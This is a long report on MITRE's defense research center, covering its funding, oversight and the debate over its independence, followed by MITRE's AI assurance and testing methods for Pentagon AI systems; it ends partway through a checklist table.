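# MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and the assurance of defense AI

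## What the center is, who pays for it and how independent it is

The National Security Engineering Center (NSEC) is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that works for the US Department of Defense. MITRE, a nonprofit corporation with headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, and McLean, Virginia, operates it. An organization that runs an FFRDC gets unusual access to its government sponsor's people and data, and in exchange gives up the right to compete with companies for government work. NSEC's work includes nuclear command and control, navigation, telecommunications, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence. MITRE's *National Security Engineering Center* lists as customers every military branch and combatant command, the intelligence agencies, and the offices of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

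MITRE also runs five other FFRDCs, as well as laboratories that serve all six. Much of its AI work carries the name of MITRE or a laboratory rather than NSEC, so a MITRE report on AI is not necessarily an NSEC product, let alone a Pentagon position.

### The rules for an FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for purchasing, sets the rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The long-standing text is section 35.017 of *Part 35*, which covers research contracts. In July 2025 the council that writes the FAR released a plain-language replacement (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025), which places the FFRDC rules at 35.401 to 35.409 (*FAR Overhaul*). The law firm Schwabe describes the rewritten FAR as an interim text that the council is turning into formal rules part by part. The FFRDC rules have barely changed in substance,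 but one sentence is firmer. Under the old wording, it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, and the new wording forbids it.

An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research or development need that neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. To do that, its staff get access to government employees, facilities and sensitive data, including the proprietary data of the government's suppliers. A normal contract would not give them this access. Most of the restrictions on such a center exist because its engineers may see the designs of rival companies. The center must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorizes it.

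The FAR forbids an FFRDC from bidding against other organizations for a federal contract, unless the contract is for running an FFRDC. This is narrower than the description in MITRE's fact sheet on its centers, which says that by law FFRDCs cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry (MITRE, 2025). The FAR's ban need not cover the parent organization or its other subsidiaries in their non-FFRDC business. The center may also answer an agency's requests for information, and it may work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector cannot supply the work.

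The written sponsorship agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review. It assesses whether the need for the center still exists, whether someone else could meet it, whether the center's managers control costs, and how well the center has performed, including whether it has stayed objective. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew the agreement. A sponsor that no longer needs its center must either transfer it to another agency or phase it out.

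NSEC's primary sponsor is the Pentagon's research and engineering office, according to Collins in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, an Air Force news article. A contracting branch at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts handles the paperwork for that office.

The 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. The Pentagon sorts its own FFRDCs into study centers, laboratories, and centers for systems engineering, which is the work of making separately built equipment function together. NSEC is a systems engineering center. RAND's defense centers mostly produce policy and strategy studies. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also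 produces studies, and its analysts support the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory invents and builds prototype hardware, while NSEC more often specifies, integrates and evaluates what others build.

### From air defense to six centers

MITRE came out of Lincoln Laboratory. In the 1950s the laboratory was developing the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers for the air defense of North America. The Air Force needed an organization to do the systems engineering and struggled to find a commercial company for it. MITRE took on the job when it was founded in 1958, and its first employees were the laboratory staff who had worked on SAGE.

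Over the following decades MITRE engineers worked on airborne warning aircraft, military satellites and the command complex inside Cheyenne Mountain. By 1989 about 3,000 of them belonged to a division for command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I). The defense center was called the C3I FFRDC until 2011, when it became the National Security Engineering Center (NSEC). MITRE credits NSEC with more than 60 years of work, which includes the decades before the name change.

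MITRE had meanwhile built up a civilian business, and when the Cold War ended, private companies complained that it had an unfair advantage in competing for civilian contracts. In January 1996 MITRE split in two. It kept the FFRDC work for the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration, and a new company, Mitretek Systems (now Noblis), took over the non-FFRDC work for other agencies.

MITRE later returned to civilian government work, taking on a center for the Internal Revenue Service in 1998, one for homeland security in 2009, one for health in 2012 and one for cybersecurity in 2014. The legal form differed from that of its earlier civilian work. Once MITRE holds a center, the sponsor can assign it suitable work directly, without MITRE having to bid against companies for each job.

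The table lists the six centers and their sponsors from MITRE's *R&D Centers*. It also shows the federal money MITRE spent in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398758* (2026), a copy of MITRE's annual federal audit data. These amounts are totals for each agency and may not exactly match each center's budget.

| Center | Sponsor | Agency money spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | $1.30 billion |
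| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | $174 million |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and IRS, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce | $125 million (IRS), $67 million (Veterans Affairs) |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | $144 million |
| Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services | $188 million |
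| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $30 million |

Another $197 million went to classified projects with no agency named. In all, MITRE spent $2.27 billion of federal money, 57 percent of it from the Department of Defense. MITRE also does AI work outside NSEC. In December 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded it $20 million to set up two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

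### The defense contract

The Air Force pays for NSEC through a long contract that it extends a year at a time. Each yearly award is the most that the Air Force expects to pay, and that amount has risen steadily.

| Year of work (October to September) | Award |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | $406.8 million |
| 2019–20 | $451 million |
| 2020–21 | $463 million |
| 2023–24 | $499 million |
| 2024–25 | $541 million |
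| 2025–26 | $583.9 million |

The last of these, which the Pentagon announced in August 2025, has since grown. HigherGov's *FA870225CB001*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists its value as $699.5 million as of April 2026, of which the Air Force had committed $377.9 million. HigherGov estimates that the contract pays for the equivalent of about 3,800 full-time staff. The contract is priced as "cost no fee", which means the government reimburses the cost of the work and adds no profit.

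Part of the growth comes from Congress, which limits how many staff-years of technical work the Pentagon may buy from its FFRDCs. The Air Force raised the ceiling on the whole multi-year contract from $4.93 billion to $5.15 billion because it expected Congress to fund more staff-years, Defense Daily reported. A 2025 modification then brought the total to $5.28 billion, with work running to September 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *MITRE Secures $101M Air Force Contract Modification for NSEC Support*.

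The award for 2025–26 ended on September 30, 2026. A public announcement of the next one is hard to find, though the 2028 end date suggests the Air Force planned to continue. The yearly award covers MITRE's support to the Air Force, not NSEC's whole budget. It is about half of the $1.30 billion MITRE spent on defense work in 2025.

### Leadership, AI staff and computing

Mark Peters became MITRE's chief executive in September 2024 after a career in nuclear energy and national security research. Keoki Jackson runs MITRE National Security, which serves the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Several vice presidents divide the defense work by customer. Marin Halper covers the Pentagon and the services, Katie Schroth the Air and Space Forces, and Austin Wang the intelligence agencies. MITRE's leadership list includes directors for the aviation, health, homeland security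 and cybersecurity centers, but nobody titled NSEC director. In August 2026 MITRE named Glenn Daly, who had led the division supporting the Office of the Secretary of Defense, to head a new Center for Engineering and Analysis (MITRE, 2026).

MITRE's AI specialists work in a different part of the company. In 2020 MITRE moved about half of its employees into MITRE Labs, a research and engineering unit whose staff work across the FFRDCs. Its AI group is the Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center. MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center* lists AI assurance, AI testing, generative AI, robotics and human-AI teaming among the group's capabilities, but gives no headcount or budget. MITRE also has an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, where staff look for risks in AI systems before agencies use them.

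Some of this work is for a sponsor, and some belongs to MITRE's independent research program, which the company describes as a main way of turning ideas into practical results. MITRE's public descriptions do not show clearly how much of that program goes to AI. This matters when judging a particular method, because a tool the Pentagon ordered and one MITRE developed on its own initiative can carry the same logo.

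In May 2024 MITRE announced the Federal AI Sandbox, a shared computing facility built on an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a supercomputer that the chipmaker sells as a package for AI work. MITRE gave the facility's capacity as one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second, at the low numerical precision that AI models tolerate. A few hundred chips can deliver that, which is enough to adapt and test models but far less than the leading AI companies use to train theirs. The sandbox is intended for federal agencies that lack such hardware, and they can use it through their existing contracts with any of the six FFRDCs.

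### The cuts of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, MITRE notified Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean by early June, out of a workforce of about 10,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had by then claimed $28.5 million in savings from cancelling 11 MITRE contracts. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025) reports that the contracts came from health agencies, tax and Treasury offices, the Social Security Administration, the federal emergency agency and a homeland security procurement office. None came from the Department of Defense. The article also cautions that reporters had found many errors in DOGE's published figures.

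The cancelled contracts explain only some of the layoffs. Peters gave another reason in an interview in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). Some of the lost jobs were in consulting, which MITRE had gradually taken on over the years, and he was already moving the company back toward running its FFRDCs and what he called "hard engineering." MITRE cut other jobs because it expected work to shrink or disappear. Neither account mentions any effect on AI work.

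### The dispute over independence

Critics of the FFRDC model have focused on how the Pentagon buys from its centers. HigherGov's entry for the current NSEC award lists one bidder and no competition, on the legal ground that only one company can provide the service. The law permits this when the agency justifies it properly, but agencies can choose to hold a competition. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, compared several agencies and found that three generally opened their FFRDC contracts to full competition and that only the Department of Defense consistently did not. The Department of Homeland Security has since awarded at least one large contract without full competition, worth $495 million over five years, for a center that RAND runs, according to a later GAO report.

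The main dispute is whether the legal ground is true. Industry representatives have argued that other organizations could give the Pentagon similar support, according to a 2022 GAO report on the defense centers. In 1993 the Department of Defense's inspector general had already gone further, faulting both the sponsors' comprehensive reviews and their justifications for awarding the contracts without competition. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other offices rejected that verdict but agreed that the review process needed improving. The question is hard to settle from outside because MITRE has held this work since 1958, and each further year makes the claim that nobody else has the knowledge more accurate.

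Hanscom's contracting branch cut the time it takes to make the yearly NSEC award from four months to one week, and Collins lists this among the efficiencies that won the branch a prize. A week may be plenty for an annual extension that no rival contests, but it means any serious scrutiny has to come from the review held every five years.

The sponsor conducts that review, so the office that funds the center and takes its advice also judges whether the center has stayed objective. NSEC's primary sponsor is the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering (the Department of Defense has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025), which also uses MITRE's help with testing AI. According to the office's web page about MITRE's support, MITRE works for its developmental test office, which writes guidance on testing systems during development. MITRE helps to draft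 test policy, is developing an approach to testing AI-enabled systems, and performs independent assessments that inform purchasing decisions. This arrangement gives MITRE a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose programs it assesses, though it is not evidence that MITRE has softened a finding to please a client.

Auditors have also criticized the Pentagon's oversight of the fees that MITRE once received on top of its costs. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) concluded that this oversight had not ensured that the fees were reasonable and consistent. The military services were partly to blame because they released contract funds late each year, so MITRE needed fee income to pay interest on its borrowing. The problem of overseeing fees should not arise on the current contract, which carries no fee.

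*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists agency oversight, competition with the private sector, noncompetitive awards and "mission creep" as issues with FFRDCs in general that are still before Congress. Peters, the head of the company, admitted to mission creep in the remark about consulting, which is the kind of work that commercial firms sell.

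MITRE defends its independence on the grounds that it has no products to promote and cannot win the production contract, so it gains no sale by telling the Pentagon that a supplier's system is poor. In MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), its general counsel, Julie Bowen, describes a bargain in which the centers get special access to government data and in exchange accept limits on conflicts of interest and on competition. MITRE says companies benefit too, because they can show their proprietary designs to an adviser that will not use them to compete. It also says its staff act as institutional memory for programs that outlast the officers and officials who run them.

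The argument from memory is persuasive for long programs, because military officers change posts every few years and a weapon system can take decades. The argument from products is also sound for commercial conflicts of interest, the kind that the FAR's competition rules address, and the 1996 split shows that outside pressure can push MITRE back when it strays into competition. But the argument does not address MITRE's dependence on its sponsor. More than half of its federal money comes from one department, and a ban on selling products does not make that department easier to criticize.

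Personal ties to industry are a smaller matter. In September 2026 MITRE appointed Jonathan Moneymaker, a former chief executive of the defense firm BlueHalo and earlier a Boeing manager, to its board of trustees (Jamison, 2026, *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees*). Having a former executive on the board does not by itself breach the conflict-of-interest rules. A GAO review of study centers, which covered spending from 2013 to 2018, confirmed that the Pentagon and the centers examined had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in place. But NSEC is an engineering center, and its staff work much closer to the choice of particular systems and suppliers than people who write policy studies do.

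## How MITRE's AI assurance process works

MITRE defines AI assurance as finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI-enabled system throughout its life, so that the system benefits its stakeholders. An AI-enabled system is a complete system, such as a drone or a planning tool, in which at least one part relies on AI. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), published by MITRE in June 2024, describes the process for civilian agencies and companies as well as the military. All five authors work for MITRE, and they name no government sponsor.

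Most of the process comes from older engineering fields, including the safety standards for machinery and medical devices. Those standards mainly address physical harm, but MITRE also counts a system's poor performance as a risk, even when nobody gets hurt.

### The four steps and the assurance plan

The process produces an assurance plan, which the system's owners update for as long as they use the system. One part of the plan covers management: the activities, the schedule and resources, the people responsible, and the organization's AI policies. Another describes the system, its requirements and its risks. The last part contains six protocols, for sharing information, tracking versions, controlling changes, handling problems, monitoring the system, and verifying and validating it.

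| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Part of the plan it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The mission problem, the proposed system, its expected uses and foreseeable misuse | A description of the system and a list of what stakeholders need to be able to trust | All of the management part, the system description and the requirements |
| Characterize and prioritize risks | The assurance needs, design details and expert judgment | A ranked list of risks | A first version of the risk assessment |
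| Evaluate risks | The ranked risks and a system or prototype to test | Evidence of how likely and how severe each risk is | The completed risk assessment |
| Manage risks | The evaluated risks | Design changes, limits on use and a record of the remaining risk | The six protocols, and an updated risk assessment |

Discovery resembles the hazard identification that safety engineers already do, but it is broader because engineers understand the risks of AI less well than those of machinery. Investigators break the intended use into parts, look up known problems with similar systems and ask stakeholders what worries them. They also look for conflicting requirements.

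The team ranks the risks by roughly estimating how severe and how likely each one is. Robbins and colleagues want the mission to weigh heavily in this ranking because developers may already know the general risks of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, but not what those risks mean for a particular job.

How strictly the team evaluates risks depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Before a purchase or deployment, testers measure whether the chance of a harmful failure is low enough. They test each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with users and in real operating conditions. Early in development, letting users try a prototype, even one on paper, may be enough.

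The team then decides how to manage each risk. It can change the software, restrict access to sensitive data, train the users, or avoid the risk by not using the system in some situations. Afterward it measures the risk again and records what remains. Some stakeholders may still find that risk too high, and the process does not require them to accept it.

### The hospital robot

MITRE's most detailed example is a prototype robot that takes patients' vital signs. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and wrote the software for it. A clinician gives the robot a task, and it drives to the patient's room, checks the patient's identity, measures the vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

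During discovery, the team noted that patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, a need that an ordinary safety review might have missed. Wasting their time therefore counted as a risk. The team then identified two hazards of particular concern. If the robot mistook one patient for another, it could put the measurements in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. If it got lost, it would delay care, and the team expected this to happen often.

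The team changed the design to deal with both hazards. It arranged the software so that the robot could measure the wrong patient only if several independent checks all failed. These include checks of the patient's wristband, name and date of birth, according to MITRE's project overview (2024). To stop the robot from getting lost for long, the team added a positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, that checks the robot's own estimate of its location.

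The team then repeated the process on the completed robot and found 58 relevant risks. The new parts could fail in new ways, though the team had designed them to fail without causing harm. The team tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, and then tested the robot itself, including with human participants. MITRE, which had built the robot and set the standard, also judged the result. Robbins and colleagues concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although some components could still be improved. They published no failure rates or threshold for "adequately", so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

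The team wrote the robot's post-deployment protocols but never put them into practice. One required staff to review every software change and run automatic tests before installing it. The pilot therefore tested the process during development but did not show whether a plan keeps a system safe over years of use.

### The laboratory and the other pilots

MITRE ran this pilot and four others in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which opened in McLean in March 2024. Miles Thompson, who leads MITRE's work on AI assurance solutions, said at the opening that MITRE had worked on AI projects for about 10 years and would now offer assurance as a service. He called the process "a stake in the ground" that could change as the field does, according to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*.

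One of the lab's tools is a protocol for discovering risks together with stakeholders. It uses a map of assurance needs from *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). The map is compiled from about 50 existing frameworks and reports, and has 11 categories, such as "secure" and "interpretable", and 66 specific needs. It separates ideas that other frameworks combine, such as security and resilience, because a team that treats two needs as one may address only one of them.

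Another tool, the Human-Centered AI Test Harness, measures how people work with an AI system. It records users' on-screen actions, matches them to the behavior under study and gives users questionnaires. Researchers can use it to find out, for example, whether people rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. The lab also keeps a searchable knowledge base of metrics, datasets, test methods and past investigations.

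The other four pilots covered a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a biometric system, and a microscope that uses AI to highlight possible cancer cells. For the microscope, MITRE wrote software that degraded the images with the kinds of poor focus, uneven lighting and lens color distortion that occur in real laboratories. The AI then had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE advised the manufacturer to refine the product before anyone used it in a clinic.

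MITRE also reviewed systems that check identity documents and faces. This was probably the biometric pilot. It found that face matching worked better for some demographic groups than others and that forged data could fool the document checks. For high-security uses, it suggested checking documents against an online database. MITRE's public accounts don't include separate results for the policy search tool or the course-of-action recommender, although the recommender seems closest to military planning.

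Robbins and colleagues drew several practical lessons from the pilots:

- Investigators need to agree at the start which problems count as AI problems. Some belong to ordinary compliance work, such as the federal rules on accessibility for people with disabilities.
- One flaw can cause several kinds of harm, and several flaws can contribute to the same harm, so fixing a single flaw may not be enough.
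- A team can stop after any step and still have something useful. The discovery report alone can help developers fix problems early.
- Developers, users and AI specialists use different words for the same things, and the process takes a lot of communication.
- Some problems have no available metric. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the field in which the system would work, which made its outputs less valid. The knowledge base was unlikely to contain a test for that.

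The lack of metrics is the most serious of these limits, because the process depends on testable requirements and risks. Where no test exists, the team has to rely on expert judgment instead.

The pilots show that the process can find real faults, but they were quick, MITRE ran them itself, and nobody compared the results with those of an ordinary engineering review. Most such methods have even less evidence behind them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI come without even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue that showing a method is effective would require a randomized study that follows organizations over time.

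### The 2025 framework for the Pentagon

MITRE helped write a version of the process for the Department of Defense, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Lead author Ariel Kapusta, a MITRE engineer, had also co-written the 2024 process. Five of the other six authors worked at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office and the successor to its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The sixth worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Contract funds paid for part of the work, but the paper does not mention NSEC.

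MITRE designed its AI assurance process to fix a problem with how the Pentagon reviews new systems. Separate offices check performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own vocabulary and paperwork. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realizing that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. The cybersecurity team may miss the same danger because it looks only for familiar software flaws, so the robot could pass both reviews.

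The framework joins these reviews into a single argument. Its top-level assurance claim, which stakeholders must be able to trust, is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" at any point in its life. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with an assurance case, an argument backed by evidence. The evidence can include the test results and safety reports that a program already has to produce.

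The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare for assurance.** Developers describe the system and its AI components, write the claims, decide what evidence would support them, and settle who will review the case and how.
2. **Establish assurance.** They test the system, fix what they find, check that the fixes worked and build up the assurance case.
3. **Maintain assurance.** Once the system is in use, its operators monitor it, handle incidents and control changes such as retraining. They reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes, and may have to return to an earlier phase.

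A system counts as assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Until then, the developers keep testing and improving the system. Their acceptance lapses if the system no longer works well or its risks become unacceptable.

The 2024 process starts with risks and ends with a better-understood system, which each stakeholder may accept or refuse. The 2025 framework instead starts with a claim, requires formal acceptance, and makes maintenance a separate phase. It also fits the Pentagon's existing purchasing and safety procedures. According to the 2025 paper, the older process was too general to fit them because MITRE had designed it for many kinds of organizations.

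Neither version sets a pass mark. Under the 2025 framework, developers set their own acceptance criteria with guidance from their organization. The framework does not set a required accuracy or a maximum level of risk, prescribe a test method, or specify who should do the testing.

### Whether flexibility speeds up fielding

Kapusta and colleagues argue that the framework would get AI systems to troops faster. Developers would know from the start what they had to show. They could use one test result for several offices instead of repeating the test or writing slightly different reports. Because the framework does not prescribe methods, a program could keep its existing procedures and add only what AI requires.

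There is a good case against setting a single pass mark, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting invoices could be disastrous in one that identifies targets. Years earlier, in its fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), CDAO had warned programs not to expect "magic" numbers to set requirements against, and told them to build assurance cases from several kinds of evidence.

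But this flexibility also weakens the claim that the framework will save time. Most of the savings are expected to come from clear and consistent requirements, yet the framework makes only the form of the assurance argument consistent. Each program still has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk is acceptable, which are the hardest questions and the ones most likely to cause delay. Two programs could follow every step for similar drones and set very different standards. A program in a hurry could also set a low standard, since developers help define the test their own system must pass.

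How well this works depends on the people making the judgments, and the Pentagon has few of them. Its chief of Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, listed gaps in the assurance workforce among the conditions his office faced (Johnson, 2025, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*). By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That month, the department reported 378 uses of AI (GAO, October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), more than an office of that size could closely review.

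GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents in four cases said that none of the requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. The sample was small, and nothing indicates that these programs used the 2025 framework, but the responses suggest that programs with a lot of discretion do not reliably set strict requirements for themselves.

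Kim and colleagues' scoring guide shows that a framework can give programs more definite guidance than the 2025 one and still fit many kinds of systems, without setting a universal pass mark. The guide describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each stage of an AI project. Assessors from outside the project team assign the grades. They can then compare how carefully the developers of two very different systems worked, even if the systems' acceptable error rates differ. The researchers have tried the guide on only two systems, neither of them military, and interviewed six experts about it.

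Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs would need more detail to apply the framework. They propose templates, worked examples and a database of common AI hazards as future work. They report no trial of the framework or measurement of time saved, so the claim about speed remains a prediction.

### Whether CDAO adopted it

CDAO does not appear to have adopted the framework, although its staff wrote most of the paper. The Pentagon cleared the paper for publication in March 2025, but that clearance only permits release. A 2026 copy of *AI Assurance*, CDAO's web page on the subject, contained only the words "Coming Soon".

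CDAO offers the AI Assurance Toolkit, which it describes as a resource for teams to evaluate their own projects. An almost identical description on Tradewinds, a CDAO website, calls it the Responsible AI Toolkit, and neither description mentions the 2025 framework. Johnson presented the toolkit as a way to document an assurance case, an idea it shares with the framework. But CDAO was already recommending assurance cases in 2022, so the toolkit is not evidence that the office took the idea from MITRE. The Pentagon's guidebooks on testing AI are a separate effort.

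In January 2026, after the paper came out, the department issued a new AI strategy that prioritizes speed, according to GAO. A framework meant to speed up fielding could suit that strategy, but only if it saves time in practice.

### MITRE's policy proposals

MITRE's method treats the risks of an AI system as dependent on its use, so its main policy recommendation is that regulators judge particular uses of AI. Robbins and colleagues consider assuring AI in general neither useful nor feasible. They would leave oversight to the agencies that already regulate each sector, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. FedScoop reported that the FAA and its industry partners have consulted MITRE about how a standard for aircraft software might cover AI.

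This approach uses regulators' knowledge of their industries, but it is less suited to flaws in a general-purpose model used in many sectors, because each regulator might have to discover the same flaw separately. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the general risks of such models may already be well understood. Johnson was less confident, saying that methods for testing whether AI systems behave as intended were still in their infancy.

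MITRE proposes a network of assurance laboratories, one for each sector, that share tools and findings. It offers its own lab as the blueprint and says that a healthcare lab at the University of Massachusetts followed it in April 2024. The idea also came up at a summit MITRE held in June 2024 for more than 150 people from over 20 federal agencies. According to MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), a summary of the event, the speakers wanted the cost of assurance to be proportionate to the risk. They had not settled how testers should decide what to test.

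MITRE has also presented assurance as a way to win public trust. In a MITRE-Harris poll published in February 2023, 48 percent of Americans believed AI was safe and secure, and 78 percent worried about malicious use.

In May 2025, MITRE (2025) submitted these proposals to the White House, which had asked for advice on a national plan for AI research. MITRE recommended relying on existing regulators, building the network of laboratories, and funding research into reusable methods for each of its four steps. It also proposed "Federal Frontier Labs", where AI companies, universities and the government would train specialized models on federal data for science, defense and intelligence. MITRE could benefit from much of this. It recommended using federally funded research centers, the kind it runs, to spur the research, and it cited its own AI Sandbox as an example of the computing facilities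 required.

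## Testing and buying AI-enabled defense systems

MITRE's assurance process depends on evidence, and for a military system much of it comes from test and evaluation, the Pentagon's formal process for finding out whether a system works, is safe and suits its mission. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. Operational testing comes later, with military users in realistic conditions. Much of MITRE's published work on testing AI is for the developmental test office.

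### Two early diagnoses

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. MITRE administered JASON's work when the group wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), so MITRE's address is on the title page, but the findings are JASON's. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), the scientists credited neural networks with "broad and unforeseen successes" but found that the networks lacked qualities engineers expect of a military system, such as reliability, and that nobody had a good way to verify them. They wanted the Pentagon to help turn AI into an engineering discipline.

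JASON's scientists saw "no present signs" of a revolution in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any task a person can, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. They considered human-like AI "at most a small part" of what mattered to the department. That judgment now looks mistaken. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. JASON's complaint about verification has proved more accurate, and the Pentagon's testers are still looking for ways around the problem.

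MITRE's early work dealt with the people who use these systems. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that military purchasing made no systematic use of research on how people work with automation. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turned that research into requirements that engineers could adapt to their own systems. For example, an engineer might require that a drone's operator can see why the drone has changed course. The guide also explains how to consult users. One of its six authors worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, but MITRE published it as its own product, not as government policy.

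As late as 2021, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues at IDA, another of the Pentagon's FFRDCs, wrote in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. By April 2024 CDAO had published guidance on testing how people and AI work together, so the Pentagon now has at least some of the advice that McDermott and colleagues found missing.

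### Building a system so that it can be tested

Testers of ordinary equipment try a limited number of conditions and infer what happens in between. An aircraft that handles well at two speeds, for example, will usually handle well at the speeds between them. This inference often fails with machine learning. According to the Department of Defense test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and testers have no underlying theory for predicting results between the conditions they tested.

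Testing a finished AI system reveals less than testing other equipment does. Testers also need to know what data the model learned from, how its developers measured its performance, and whether they set some data aside for a fair test. Developers have to record all this as they work, and the government may not get the records unless the contract requires them.

MITRE based its 2023 recommendations on this reasoning. *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), a slide summary of a longer report, names the developmental test office as the sponsor and does not mention NSEC. CDAO, other Pentagon test offices, IDA and several universities contributed. The slides state that the views are MITRE's and not an official government position.

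| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Involve testers before the purchase, base use cases on real missions and try early prototypes |
| Contract | Require documents on the data, the model and its evaluation, and settle who has rights to the data |
| Development | Test the model as a subsystem, hold back key data for later tests and report results to the official testers |
| Formal testing | Test the whole system after the model, including its resistance to attacks specific to AI |
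| Use | Monitor performance, collect users' feedback, improve the model and keep the records current |

The required documents are called cards. A data card gives the source of the data, its licenses and how people labeled it. A model card describes the model's purpose, training data, measured quality and limitations. An evaluation card records the test methods, conditions and results. The testers check the data and model cards throughout development and update the evaluation card whenever either changes, so that nobody relies on a test of an older model.

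The team worked through three examples: recognizing tanks in images, sorting Arabic paper documents, and suggesting battlefield actions in training. In the tank example, testers know the right answer for each image. The document system is harder to test because it combines several AI components, each of which may need test data with different labels (MITRE, 2025). Translation has no single right answer, so testers must check specific requirements, such as whether names are correct. They also need to find out whether analysts can confirm the system's results.

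The test office was looking for four or five programs to try the recommendations in 2023, at no extra charge, and hoped to use the lessons in future policy. In 2024 MITRE continued the work for the same sponsor by adapting the digital models that engineers use to design a system, so that the models could represent its AI components (MITRE, 2024).

### The 2025 trustworthiness metric

In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) turned the earlier recommendations into a tool for planning tests. Both belonged to the MITRE team supporting the developmental test office. They propose a "trustworthiness metric" made up of checklists about how a program is building its system. The lead tester completes the checklists with the program manager and technical experts. They can repeat this as the design changes, but must finish the final round before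 the program settles its test strategy.

One checklist covers derived requirements, the detailed requirements that a program office draws from its general ones. It has 14 items. They include whether end users helped to write the requirements, whether the system logs its activity, what it does outside the model's safe limits, and how operators will know when to retrain the model. Each answer leads to advice for the testers:

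| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Has the program defined the limits of the system's hardware? | Test up to those limits | Run the hardware until it fails |
| Does the program have a way to swap out the model? | Have an AI expert examine the written procedure | Ask for a live demonstration of retraining and redeploying the model, and note any risk to the mission |

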